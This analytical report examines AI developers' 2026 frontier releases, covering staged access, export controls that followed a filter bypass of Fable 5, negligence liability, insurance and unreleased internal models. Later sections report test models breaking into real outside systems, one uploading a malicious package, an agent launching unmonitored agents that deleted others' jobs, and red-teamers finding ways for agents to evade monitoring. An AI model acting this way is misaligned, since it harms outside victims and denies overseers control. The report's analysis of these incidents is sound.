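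Anthropic first gave Mythos 5 to the Project Glasswing partners, with the filters on security work removed. It also planned a programme for a few biology researchers, who would get the model with the biology and chemistry filters removed but the security filters kept. This way, approved users get only the sensitive abilities their work requires. Anthropic said it would let more security organisations apply for Mythos 5, but its head of product management, Dianne Penn, told Axios that there was no clear timeline.

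This arrangement let Anthropic earn money from nearly all of the model's abilities while keeping the riskiest ones restricted. It depends on the filters working. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past the filters on any subject, but found none. AISI made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks preventing universal jailbreaks entirely is probably impossible and aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can catch people using them.

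Catching them requires records, so Anthropic began keeping all traffic to its Mythos-class models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers who use the models through other companies' platforms. It said it would not train models on the data. Some businesses handle information that they cannot let a supplier store, so the rule may have deterred them from using Fable. OpenAI warned that its more permissive models might be unavailable to customers who don't want it to keep any data.

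US export controls interrupted access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 later in June. Anthropic kept the two-version arrangement when it restored access, and used it again for version 5.2.

### Who gains and loses from early access

An AI company affects competition in other industries when it decides who gets its best model first. CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco sell security products and had access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. Competitors outside the project could not use the model to improve their own products. Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models, including Mythos Preview, had done the equivalent of a year's penetration testing (attacking one's own systems to find weaknesses) in under three weeks. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the launch partners. A bank without access would have had to search its systems with weaker models, even if it was as exposed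 to attack as JPMorganChase.

People outside the programme also benefit. When Microsoft or the Linux Foundation fixes a flaw, everyone who installs the update is safer. This is a good argument for starting with organisations whose software many others use. Starting with them helps less with software that a hospital or a local government wrote for itself, because nobody else is likely to look for its flaws.

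Volunteers who maintain open-source software received much of the extra work. They had to deal with thousands of new flaws while already struggling with poor AI-written reports. Anthropic gave only $4 million in donations, compared with $100 million in credits for searching for flaws. Companies could pay their own staff to fix their code, which partly explains why they fixed flaws faster.

Early access also gives the developer considerable influence. Partners get used to its tools and tell it what works, and companies that want to protect themselves have a reason to stay on good terms with the developer. But the developer also takes on some responsibility for which organisations it chooses. If attackers hit a hospital that Anthropic had turned away, people would ask why it had given access to a bank instead.

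OpenAI's automatic checks avoid some of these judgements and let in small companies that would never appear on a list of important partners. They are also easier to cheat, as resellers have shown by forging identity documents to get access to Claude. Anthropic's slower selection makes cheating harder but leaves out far more honest defenders. In June, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced security tools, but it had admitted about 200.

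## Does being ahead bring more government action and more liability?

Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale on 9 June 2026, and the US government forced it off the market three days later. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) describes the measure as the first export control to target specific AI models. Export controls restrict who may receive a technology, and can apply to foreigners living in the United States as well as people abroad.

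### The export controls of June 2026

On 2 June, ten days before the order, President Trump had signed an executive order to set up government testing of the most advanced models for up to a month before their public release. Developers could choose whether to take part, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026).

Soon after Fable 5 came out, researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around the model's filters. They got it to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report, and on 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. Its older models stayed on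 sale.

The official reason was national security, but Anthropic said the order did not explain the concern. A senior official later blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The official said Anthropic had not taken the warnings seriously and had claimed that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was unreachable at a wellness retreat. A source close to Anthropic denied there was a retreat and said executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. The source also said officials gave no details in their first call and asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes.

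The two sides also disagreed about how serious the bypass was. Officials believed it unlocked Mythos 5's full hacking abilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says it exposed only routine defensive work. In the company's tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and all eight models it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that dozens of security executives signed a letter that similarly argued that any model built to write secure code can do such things.

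On 26 June, the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and the public could use Fable 5 again the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that in return Anthropic would look for and fix security problems, tell officials about any malicious activity it found, and help write standards for later models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

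Anthropic's own list of commitments is longer. It promised to give officials early access to some new models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about serious bypasses, provide staff and a "significant" amount of computing for government testing and research, and work on a voluntary standard for the whole industry. Before the relaunch, it trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter inconveniences customers too, because it flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

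Anthropic has not published an estimate of the revenue it lost. The models were offline for about 19 days, when the company was selling roughly $65 billion a year. If Fable 5 would have raised sales by 5% to 20%, the shutdown cost between $170 million and $680 million. The lower end is more likely, because customers could go back to Opus 4.8 and many subscribers were due to get Fable 5 at no extra charge until 22 June. The damage to Anthropic's reputation may have been larger. David Linthicum, a cloud-computing analyst, told Roytburg that foreign customers might gradually switch to suppliers in their own countries.

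### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic was already in a dispute with another part of the government. In February 2026, it refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, because that could include mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon labeled the company a supply-chain risk, which marks it as a threat to national security.

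Anthropic sued, and in August a federal district court largely agreed that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its speech. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a divided appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's designation in September. The two courts were considering designations under different laws, as *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains. The appeals court's majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

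The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began over contract terms, so a supplier with the second-best model could have had the same dispute. The quality of Anthropic's models may still have made the dispute more consequential. In June, the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models and would no longer depend on a single AI provider, which suggests it had depended heavily on Anthropic.

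### Whether Anthropic's lead caused the order

The government treated models of similar ability quite differently.

| Model | Who could use it | Known US restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations from April | None |
| GPT-5.5 | The public from April | None |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | The public | None |
| Claude Fable 5 | The public from 9 June | Export controls, 12 to 30 June |
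| Claude Mythos 5 | Approved organisations from 9 June | Export controls, partly eased on 26 June |
| GPT-5.6 | Vetted partners at first | Request to limit the launch |

Being ahead did not by itself lead to export controls. Mythos Preview was probably further ahead of its rivals in April than Fable 5 was in June, yet the government did not restrict Mythos Preview while only a few organisations could use it.

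Officials acted within days of the Amazon report, so the bypass explains the timing of the order. But it does not explain why they chose these two models, if Anthropic is right that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws. Fable 5 had stronger hacking abilities than those models, held back by filters, so officials who thought the filters had failed could reasonably worry more about it.

Hostility towards Anthropic explains less about the order than it might seem to. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, celebrated the order, but the Commerce Department issued it and lifted it less than three weeks later, while the Pentagon kept its own designation in place. Officials who mainly wanted to hurt Anthropic could also have applied the order to its older models, which were earning nearly all of its revenue.

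The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. This is the strongest evidence that capability mattered, because OpenAI had no comparable feud with the Pentagon and its model scored within a point of Fable 5 on Artificial Analysis' index in July. Officials were apparently worried about any model this capable. But the government made only a request of OpenAI, before a wide launch, whereas it gave Anthropic a binding order after one.

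Going first probably made Anthropic's treatment harsher. Several sources told Fox Business that officials had warned the company its release would be the first test of the new executive order. Nobody had yet agreed how serious a bypass had to be before the government should act, so the two sides had to settle this while the product was offline, and OpenAI could watch what happened. Anthropic's bad relations with the government probably made matters worse, because officials who distrusted the company had less reason to accept its assurance that the flaws were minor.

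Some analysts suspected Amazon's motives, since it sells competing models and is developing its own. But Amazon had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic and, according to some reports, took its findings to Anthropic first. Whatever Amazon's motives for raising the alarm, the government decided how to respond.

### What the government asks for before a release

No federal rule requires a company to get permission before it releases a model in the United States. In the June executive order, Trump expressly disclaimed any authority to create licences, preclearance or permits for AI models, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. The order asks developers to share certain models with the government up to 30 days before other partners get access, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *New executive order shifts US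 AI policy toward national security*. Under that wording, officials would see a model before any outside companies did, even a small group like the first Mythos users.

A 30-day wait would not necessarily delay a launch if the company is still doing its own tests. If it did, a company with Anthropic's third-quarter revenue would forgo between $0.3 billion and $1.1 billion, again assuming the model would lift sales by 5% to 20%.

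The White House finished the detailed testing framework on 3 August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The framework focuses on hacking ability. More than five weeks later, the government still had not published it, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that large developers had read it, but that the government had mostly left out open-source developers. The secrecy gives established companies an advantage because they can prepare for tests that newcomers have not seen.

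Shortly before the framework was ready, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed open questions, including which models count as frontier models and whether the testing is truly voluntary. The June episode suggests that a leading company would be unwise to refuse testing. A developer can skip the tests without breaking any rule, but the Commerce Department can still use its separate export powers once the model is on sale.

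Anthropic has also promised the government early access to models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security. The promise would not cover a model that only matched an existing one. Anthropic wants lawmakers to turn such commitments into rules that apply equally to every frontier developer, which would remove part of the disadvantage of being ahead.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and to publish a report on each new frontier model before or when they release the model. Developers do not need the state's approval to release a model. The Trump administration opposes such state AI laws and has tried to override them.

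### How negligence law treats the first developer

A company that gets through government testing can still face lawsuits if someone uses its model to cause harm. In the United States, most of these claims would be for negligence. The injured person has to show that the developer owed them a duty of care and did not take reasonable care, that this failure caused the harm, and that the developer could have foreseen that kind of harm.

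American judges often explain reasonable care with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A precaution is reasonable if its burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose a six-week delay would cost a developer $1.6 billion and would lower the chance of a $100 billion disaster by two percentage points. The delay would prevent an expected $2 billion of harm, so skipping it would be careless. If it lowered the chance by only one point, it would prevent an expected $1 billion of harm, which is less than it would cost, so the developer could reasonably skip it.

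Courts rarely have numbers like these and usually ask about a specific missing precaution, such as a filter. But under the formula, the leader has a stronger duty than a follower to take precautions. When only one company offers a dangerous ability, its precautions can keep that ability away from attackers. A follower's precautions achieve less if attackers can use the leader's model instead.

A leader releasing a new AI ability may also have no industry custom to cite in its defense. Anthropic acknowledged in its August account of its safeguards, for example, that developers have no agreed way to describe how serious a bypass is. Even where a custom exists, following it usually helps a defendant but doesn't settle the matter. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. The court held the tugs' owners liable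 even though most tug owners did not supply radios.

The first company to sell a model with a dangerous ability can instead set the safety custom that courts use to judge later sellers. After Anthropic released Fable 5 with hacking filters, a rival that sold a similar model without them would have had to explain why. *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024), a report by Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey for the research organisation RAND, argues that developers increase their legal exposure if they do not use the industry's leading safety practices. A leader's precautions therefore give it some protection, and they may also increase the legal exposure of followers that don't match them.

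Foreseeability is harder for Anthropic to contest because it has written so much about what might go wrong. It warned that Fable 5 could do serious damage without its safeguards. A lawyer would also quote its 2 June statement that it had not yet built good enough safeguards, and ask what changed before the release a week later. Anthropic tells investors in the S-1 that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation" (Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*).

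This could discourage companies from testing for dangers or writing about them. But a company that says nothing may still be liable, because courts also ask what a reasonable developer would have found out. A company that tests a model, finds a danger and fixes it has evidence that it took care.

### Why a leader cannot say the help was available elsewhere

To prove causation, a claimant normally has to show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's carelessness. Suppose an attacker uses a model to break into a hospital's computers, and five other models on sale could have given the same help. The developer can argue that a better filter would have made no difference, because the attacker would have switched to another model.

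That argument can fail even for a follower. Courts often hold someone responsible for harm they actually caused, even if another person was about to cause it. A man who shoots his neighbour is still responsible for the death even if the neighbour was about to drink poison. No American court is known to have decided how this principle applies to interchangeable AI models.

When no rival offers the ability, the argument mostly fails because the attacker had no other model to use. A working filter would probably have stopped the attack or made it much harder. The developer could still say that a skilled hacker might have carried out the attack without AI, or that a weaker model might have managed it with more time. But this would contradict its marketing if it had told customers that the model could do what no other could.

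Anthropic relied on this comparison in June when it told the government that weaker models could reproduce everything in Amazon's report. It has since written the comparison into a draft system for rating bypasses. IT Brief New Zealand reports that finding a certain flaw before it was disclosed would have given attackers a major advantage, but finding it now would give them none, because scanners and existing models can also find it. The EU's code of practice for AI developers also allows comparisons with existing models.

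The leader's exposure therefore shrinks as rivals catch up. This defence depends on which other tools were available when the attacker acted, so a developer with a three-month lead cannot use it for attacks during roughly those three months. That remains true even if ten companies sell the same ability by the time of the trial.

A developer may be liable even when the harm comes from an attacker's crime. American courts often treat a criminal's free choice as breaking the chain of causation, but they make an exception when the risk of that crime is the reason the defendant should have taken care. A company that adds filters because it expects hackers to misuse its model would struggle to argue that such misuse was unforeseeable.

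### What courts have not decided

Most of this reasoning comes from cases about tugboats, guns and other physical products. Lawsuits over AI have so far mainly concerned harm to chatbot users.

In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to pursue product-liability claims over her son's suicide against Character, a company founded by former Google engineers who had worked on LaMDA. Google was also a defendant. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court ruled on whether a chatbot counts as a product. According to the blog post *Anthropic's IPO and AI's reckoning with scale* (2026), OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, face claims in another Florida case that the company sold ChatGPT as safe despite known risks.

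*Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in California in August 2025, relates more directly to release timing. The parents of a 16-year-old who killed himself allege that OpenAI squeezed months of safety testing on its GPT-4o model into one week to launch it a day before a Google event. OpenAI denies that it caused his death. If a jury accepted the parents' account, competitive pressure would become evidence of carelessness, and companies would have to be more careful about what they write down when they bring a launch forward.

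None of these cases tests what a developer owes to strangers when someone else uses its model to attack them. Claims over a cyberattack face an added obstacle, because many American courts do not allow negligence claims for purely financial losses.

Courts have also not decided whether building frontier AI is an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives. A company that carries on such an activity can be liable for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts should treat some frontier development this way. Courts consider, among other factors, whether an activity is in common use, so being the only company to offer an ability would count against it.

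### Insurance

Companies usually insure themselves against large legal claims, but insurers have little experience with AI. Anthropic warns in its S-1 that a catastrophic AI incident may exceed what any single insurer, and perhaps the whole industry, can cover. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) adds that insurers may also lack the expertise.

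Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover even a smaller loss, the $1.5 billion the company agreed to pay authors to settle a copyright case, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. Semafor reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks in 2025, though sources disputed the figure. Even $300 million would have paid only a fifth of Anthropic's settlement.

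Anthropic has also given some customers uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover certain losses without limit. These make it easier to sell to cautious businesses, but Anthropic has to pay even if the losses are larger than expected. The cost of insuring its directors and officers against lawsuits has been rising too.

Being ahead probably makes insurance harder to buy. Insurers set prices by looking at past claims, and there are none for a new ability. Semafor compares this to the 2010s, when insurers lost heavily on cyberattacks before they learned to price the risk. A follower can buy cover later, once insurers have seen what went wrong for the leader.

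A shortage of insurance also makes lawsuits a weaker deterrent. A company cannot pay more than it has, so if a disaster would bankrupt it anyway, the threat of larger damages gives it no further reason to be careful. To address this, Weil proposes punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have become catastrophes. Under such a rule, a leader could owe far more than the cost of the harm it caused.

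### What Anthropic tells investors about politics and customers

Anthropic says in the S-1 that it could be "disproportionately or selectively targeted", according to Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reports that the possible consequences include investigations, worse treatment in government contracts and staff visa decisions, and enforcement that similar rivals might not face. The company also discloses an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer and competition law, and says export controls could return.

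Anthropic blames this risk on its public positions on AI safety and its political activity, and it plans to continue both. It does not say that officials single it out for having the best model. Its account supports the view that its poor relations with the government are largely separate from its lead, although Anthropic may prefer to describe them that way.

A prospectus is also a weak guide to how likely these risks are, because companies list every danger they can think of to protect themselves from shareholders' lawsuits. These warnings are more credible than most because some of the events have already happened. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic, referring to the order to federal agencies and the Pentagon's designation, says it "may experience material revenue losses" but gives no figure.

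Business customers might react badly to either a safety failure or too much caution. Anthropic warns that a severe incident could damage customers' trust in the company, and that the Pentagon dispute could lead them to delay purchases, buy nothing or demand extra protection in their contracts. But it also says that delaying or restricting a model for more testing could harm customer relationships. The June shutdown combined several of these problems, since customers had just started using the product when they lost it over doubts about its safeguards.

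### The 2026 testing incidents

Several accidents in the summer of 2026 allow a comparison of how companies fared after similar failures. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. Staff had told the models they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet, according to Anthropic's paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). In one case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had acted recklessly by discounting signs that the systems were real, but it found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

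Other developers had the same problem. Meta confirmed that one of its models had hacked another company during testing, CNN reported in August. In September, The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems.

These accidents raise simpler legal questions than misuse by customers does. The developers ran the tests themselves, so they could not blame a criminal or say that the victim would have suffered the same attack from someone else's model. A company with a less capable model can be just as careless with an internet connection, but a more capable model can do more damage once it gets out, and a company that sells a model with advanced hacking skills has to run more of these tests.

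The government's best-known step after the first breaches applied to the whole industry. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, notes that the White House completed its framework for these tests weeks after AI agents had breached companies. Trump had ordered the framework in June, so the breaches may have added urgency but did not cause it. The government did not respond with export controls like those on Fable 5, even though the models involved had entered real systems. Amazon's researchers had only got Fable 5 to identify flaws and write code showing how to exploit one. This contrast suggests that the Fable 5 controls depended a good deal on their circumstances, including a public launch and an argument over who had ignored whom.

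Anthropic does not seem to have lost many customers over the incidents either. Its growth slowed in the third quarter, but the slowdown had begun before its first disclosure on 30 July. At the end of the autumn, more of the American businesses in Ramp's data were still paying Anthropic than any other AI supplier. The press covered each incident as it came out, and Anthropic reported more of them than Meta or Google. Some of that difference may reflect how thoroughly it searched its records and how much it chose to publish, so the number of disclosures does not show that its models escaped more often.

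## Why keep the strongest model for internal use?

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had built "Model 2", a model more capable than Mythos 5, and had no plans to release it. It did so in a risk report, a document about the dangers of its models that its own safety policy requires it to publish. Approved organisations could buy access to the Mythos models, but Anthropic did not offer Model 2 to any customer.

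### What Anthropic disclosed about Model 2

Anthropic described Model 2 as a "noticeable improvement" on Mythos 5 for many internal tasks, though a smaller improvement than Mythos Preview was on Opus 4.6. Its researchers used Model 2 heavily to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering work, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

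The size of the improvement depends on the test. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's index of general ability, or about a month of normal progress. It did much better on CoBench, a test based on the company's own research. CoBench gives a model a snapshot of Anthropic's code, logs, messages and documents from a past date, and asks it to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Model 2 succeeded 62.8% of the time, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score at least 85%. But Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, more than its successor Mythos 5, so CoBench is an imperfect guide even to research ability.

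Anthropic told Axios that it kept Model 2 internal because the model was one of many exploratory versions that it routinely trains and doesn't intend to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*). Mowshowitz suggests other possible reasons. Anthropic may have specialised the model for internal work, thought it too dangerous to sell, or worried that it would speed up rivals. He also points out that few customers had adopted Fable 5, which weakens the case for selling something stronger.

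Anthropic's explanation is believable because it soon had something better to sell. On 1 September it released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which it said were distinct from Model 2. In that day's system card, Mythos 5.1 scored 2.5 points higher than Mythos 5 on the index of general ability, a bigger gain than Model 2's, although the margins of error are several points wide. To sell Model 2, Anthropic would have had to build and test safeguards for a product it might have replaced within weeks.

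### OpenAI's unreleased models

OpenAI has told the public about some of its internal models by publishing their proofs. In May 2026, one of them disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. On 4 December, OpenAI published six papers in which an internal model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (December 2026).

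Mathematical results are a good way for a company to get credit for a model without selling it, because anyone with the training can check a proof, and a computer can check the main topology result. Rivals learn that such a result is possible, but they get no access to the model.

Outsiders can learn little else about the model from the proofs, which do not show how many problems it failed to solve, what each attempt cost, or whether it can also break into computer networks. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models at both companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) does not name the algorithms or describe the methods. The companies had good reason to withhold these details, but outsiders could learn even less from the statement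 than from the proofs.

### The business calculation

A company can release a model and still use it in research, as Anthropic did with Opus 5 and Fable 5.1. The case for withholding a model therefore depends only on what the company gains by keeping it to itself.

One benefit of keeping the strongest model internal is that it frees computing capacity for research. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned almost $7 of revenue for each dollar it spent on serving customers. At that rate, moving chips from customers to research is expensive, although a company would presumably cut its least profitable work first.

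Suppose Anthropic withheld a model that would have raised its sales by 5%. At its third-quarter revenue, 12 weeks without the model would cost about $0.8 billion. If the next model would raise sales by 20%, or $260 million a week, the chips freed by withholding the first model would have to bring the next one forward by three weeks to make up the loss. But even if withholding the model freed a quarter of the capacity that serves customers, research computing would grow by only about 6%, because Anthropic already spends about four times as much on research computing as on serving customers. A six-month project would then finish about a week and a half sooner, assuming research speeds up in proportion. The time saved would probably be smaller, because customers would still use chips to run older models.

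Chip constraints alone therefore rarely justify withholding a model that customers want. Withholding is easier to justify when a model is very expensive to run, or when it is so similar to the company's existing products that hardly anyone would pay more for it, as may have been true of Model 2.

Keeping a model internal also stops other developers from distilling that model or using it in their own research. In the August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that its work speeds up other developers in both these ways, and also leads them to invest more when they see what is possible and profitable.

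Keeping a model internal does not make it completely safe from outsiders. Mowshowitz reports that a few contractors exploited a weakness to get unrestricted access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic reviewed the logs and considered the risk low. Mowshowitz also criticises the company for treating theft by foreign governments as beyond the scope of its current security standard, an exclusion that matters more as its internal models improve.

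However, the company misses problems that customers would have found. Amazon's researchers, for instance, needed only days to find a way around Fable 5's filters. Staff also use a model for a narrower range of work than millions of customers do. A developer that intends to sell the model's successor will have to find some of those problems later, in a stronger model.

Employees and investors may lose patience too. Google lost staff over its reluctance to release LaMDA, and an unreleased model earns nothing that a company can report to shareholders. Publishing a famous proof does not pay for data centres, though it may satisfy researchers who want recognition.

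### How much the research benefit is worth

OpenAI published the best available figures in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026). It estimates that when its agents were given research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, they completed 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to customers.

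If tasks of this length fill half of a researcher's time and the agents finish 46% of them, the researcher saves 23% of the working day and can do about 1.3 times as much work. The same calculation for March gives 1.13 times. Both figures leave out any help with longer tasks, as well as the time people spend describing tasks, checking answers and cleaning up after failures. Researchers also choose which tasks to hand over, so part of the improvement could come from choosing better.

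The cost is also large. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or nearly $600,000 over a 240-day working year. OpenAI pays much less than that to run its own models, but it could have sold the same capacity for roughly list price if customers wanted it.

When Anthropic surveyed its technical staff about Mythos Preview, they reported being, on average, about four times as productive as they would be without AI. But Anthropic estimated that its overall progress was less than twice as fast. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, suspects that the staff's estimates were too high.

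Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold at double the normal rate of progress, meaning two years' worth in one. Anthropic later warned investors that it might soon reach this threshold. By September, it had seen no sustained doubling caused by AI, though it said its measures would be slow to detect a recent change.

None of these figures isolates the value of having a better model than customers have. OpenAI's count covers all its agents, and much of their benefit would remain if they ran on a model already on sale. The comparison between Model 2 and Mythos 5 comes closer to measuring that value. A gain of 12.5 percentage points on CoBench would save researchers a good deal of debugging, but it is not nearly enough to replace them.

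### Models that help build their successors

The benefit could become much larger if each model helps to build a better one. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's work has changed since 2021. At first, people wrote all the code. Then chatbots supplied short pieces of it, and later agents edited whole files. Today, agents run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents. In the possible next stage, which Anthropic calls "closing the loop", agents could build and train models themselves.

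In Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, Anthropic's business plan depends on this stage. He adds that Anthropic mostly treats the danger of misbehaving models as an ordinary business problem in the filing, and he thinks it plays down both the danger and how much it would pay for safety. OpenAI has a similar ambition. It said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had met its goal of an "automated research intern" and wanted an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

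If Anthropic and OpenAI are right, a modest internal lead could grow, because the company with the best research model would build the next one sooner. The benefit of withholding a model would then go far beyond the chips it saves. Scientific American reports that critics are not convinced that AI is close to building its successors. The evidence up to November supports a more limited claim. Agents' success on short tasks doubled in seven months, but they still failed at more than half of those tasks. METR also found Mythos 5.1 below expert level at open-ended research that requires judgement, which a company would need to automate before its models could build their own successors.

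### What outsiders cannot see

Governments, customers and independent researchers mostly judge the state of AI by the models they can use. When companies keep their best models internal, outsiders may underestimate what AI can do and prepare too late. Rivals may also misjudge how far behind they are, and speed up or slow down as a result.

Outside reviewers depend heavily on what the company tells them. Anthropic's February risk report rated the danger from automated research as very low. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR says it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in that report. METR also considered evidence that had appeared since the release of Opus 4.6, the model the report covered. Outsiders cannot gather that kind of evidence about a model they never get access to.

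METR had 10 business days of direct access to Mythos 5.1 before release, but based its assessment mainly on information from Anthropic, including 212 benchmark scores and an interview with an employee. Anthropic removed many of its best early indicators of faster research from the public version of its report because they are sensitive. It also says it is less sure of its conclusions because its most concrete tests have become too easy for its models.

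The usual defense of keeping a model internal is that it reaches far fewer people. Criminals cannot sign up for it, and the company can monitor how employees use it. Anthropic now reviews a model before staff start using it, and first tried Model 2 in settings with stronger controls. The defense is a fairly persuasive answer to worries about misuse, because the main danger of misuse comes from outsiders.

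Internal use can involve many people. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on some contractors' conversations, which were labeled as internal use, for 11 months up to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Mowshowitz notes that about 50,000 people took part. Anthropic judged the overall biological risk to be low, but worried that it might have made other similar mistakes.

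The reply is also weaker when the worry is the model's own behaviour. An internal model may have access to the code, chips and training data of its successors. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that the near-term risk of AI sabotage is likely to be greatest inside major AI companies, where a model could influence how the next one is trained or tested. The company says it has found no sign of models plotting such sabotage. But it disclosed that it did not monitor one employee's AI use, and that an agent working for that employee launched other unmonitored agents on very sensitive computers. They were discovered only after one deleted other people's computing jobs, apparently by accident. SiliconANGLE reports that an unreleased model was also responsible for one of the break-ins during the summer's security tests, so withholding it from release did not prevent it from reaching outside systems.

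OpenAI's monitoring had gaps as well. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) reports that two researchers found several ways for an agent to avoid it. When they began, OpenAI was not monitoring any of its reinforcement learning runs. It now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

### What companies have to report

The public learned about Model 2 because Anthropic has a voluntary policy of publishing a risk report every three to six months, from which it can remove sensitive details. The August report covered events only up to 15 July, so readers were already a month behind. Once Anthropic's models reach the threshold for automated research, the policy calls for at least one independent outside reviewer. Before then, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses most of the company's directors, can ask for a review, but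 according to Mowshowitz it had not done so for the August report.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also covers agents used only inside the company if they substantially advance the frontier. But a company can test an internal model without telling the public about it.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. They must also send summaries of their assessments of those risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set. But the summaries are exempt from public-records requests, and developers don't have to publish a report on a new model until they release it. A company could therefore obey the law without ever telling the public that a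 model like Model 2 exists.

The EU's AI Act leaves a similar gap. Most of its duties for general-purpose models apply when a developer puts a model on the market. Its preamble exempts a developer's own model if it is used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Lawyers could argue over whether Model 2 qualifies, since Anthropic used it to generate training data that may have gone into models the company sells.

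The window for voluntary federal testing is the 30 days before other partners get access to a model, so it would never open for a model kept for internal use.

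## How do safety policies make release depend on what rivals do?

Anthropic's safety policy can oblige it to delay a very capable model, but since February 2026 the strictest of these obligations have applied only when its rivals are in certain positions. A promise that depends on rivals in this way is a competitor-contingent commitment. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also considered rivals in their safety policies, mostly as a reason to do less.

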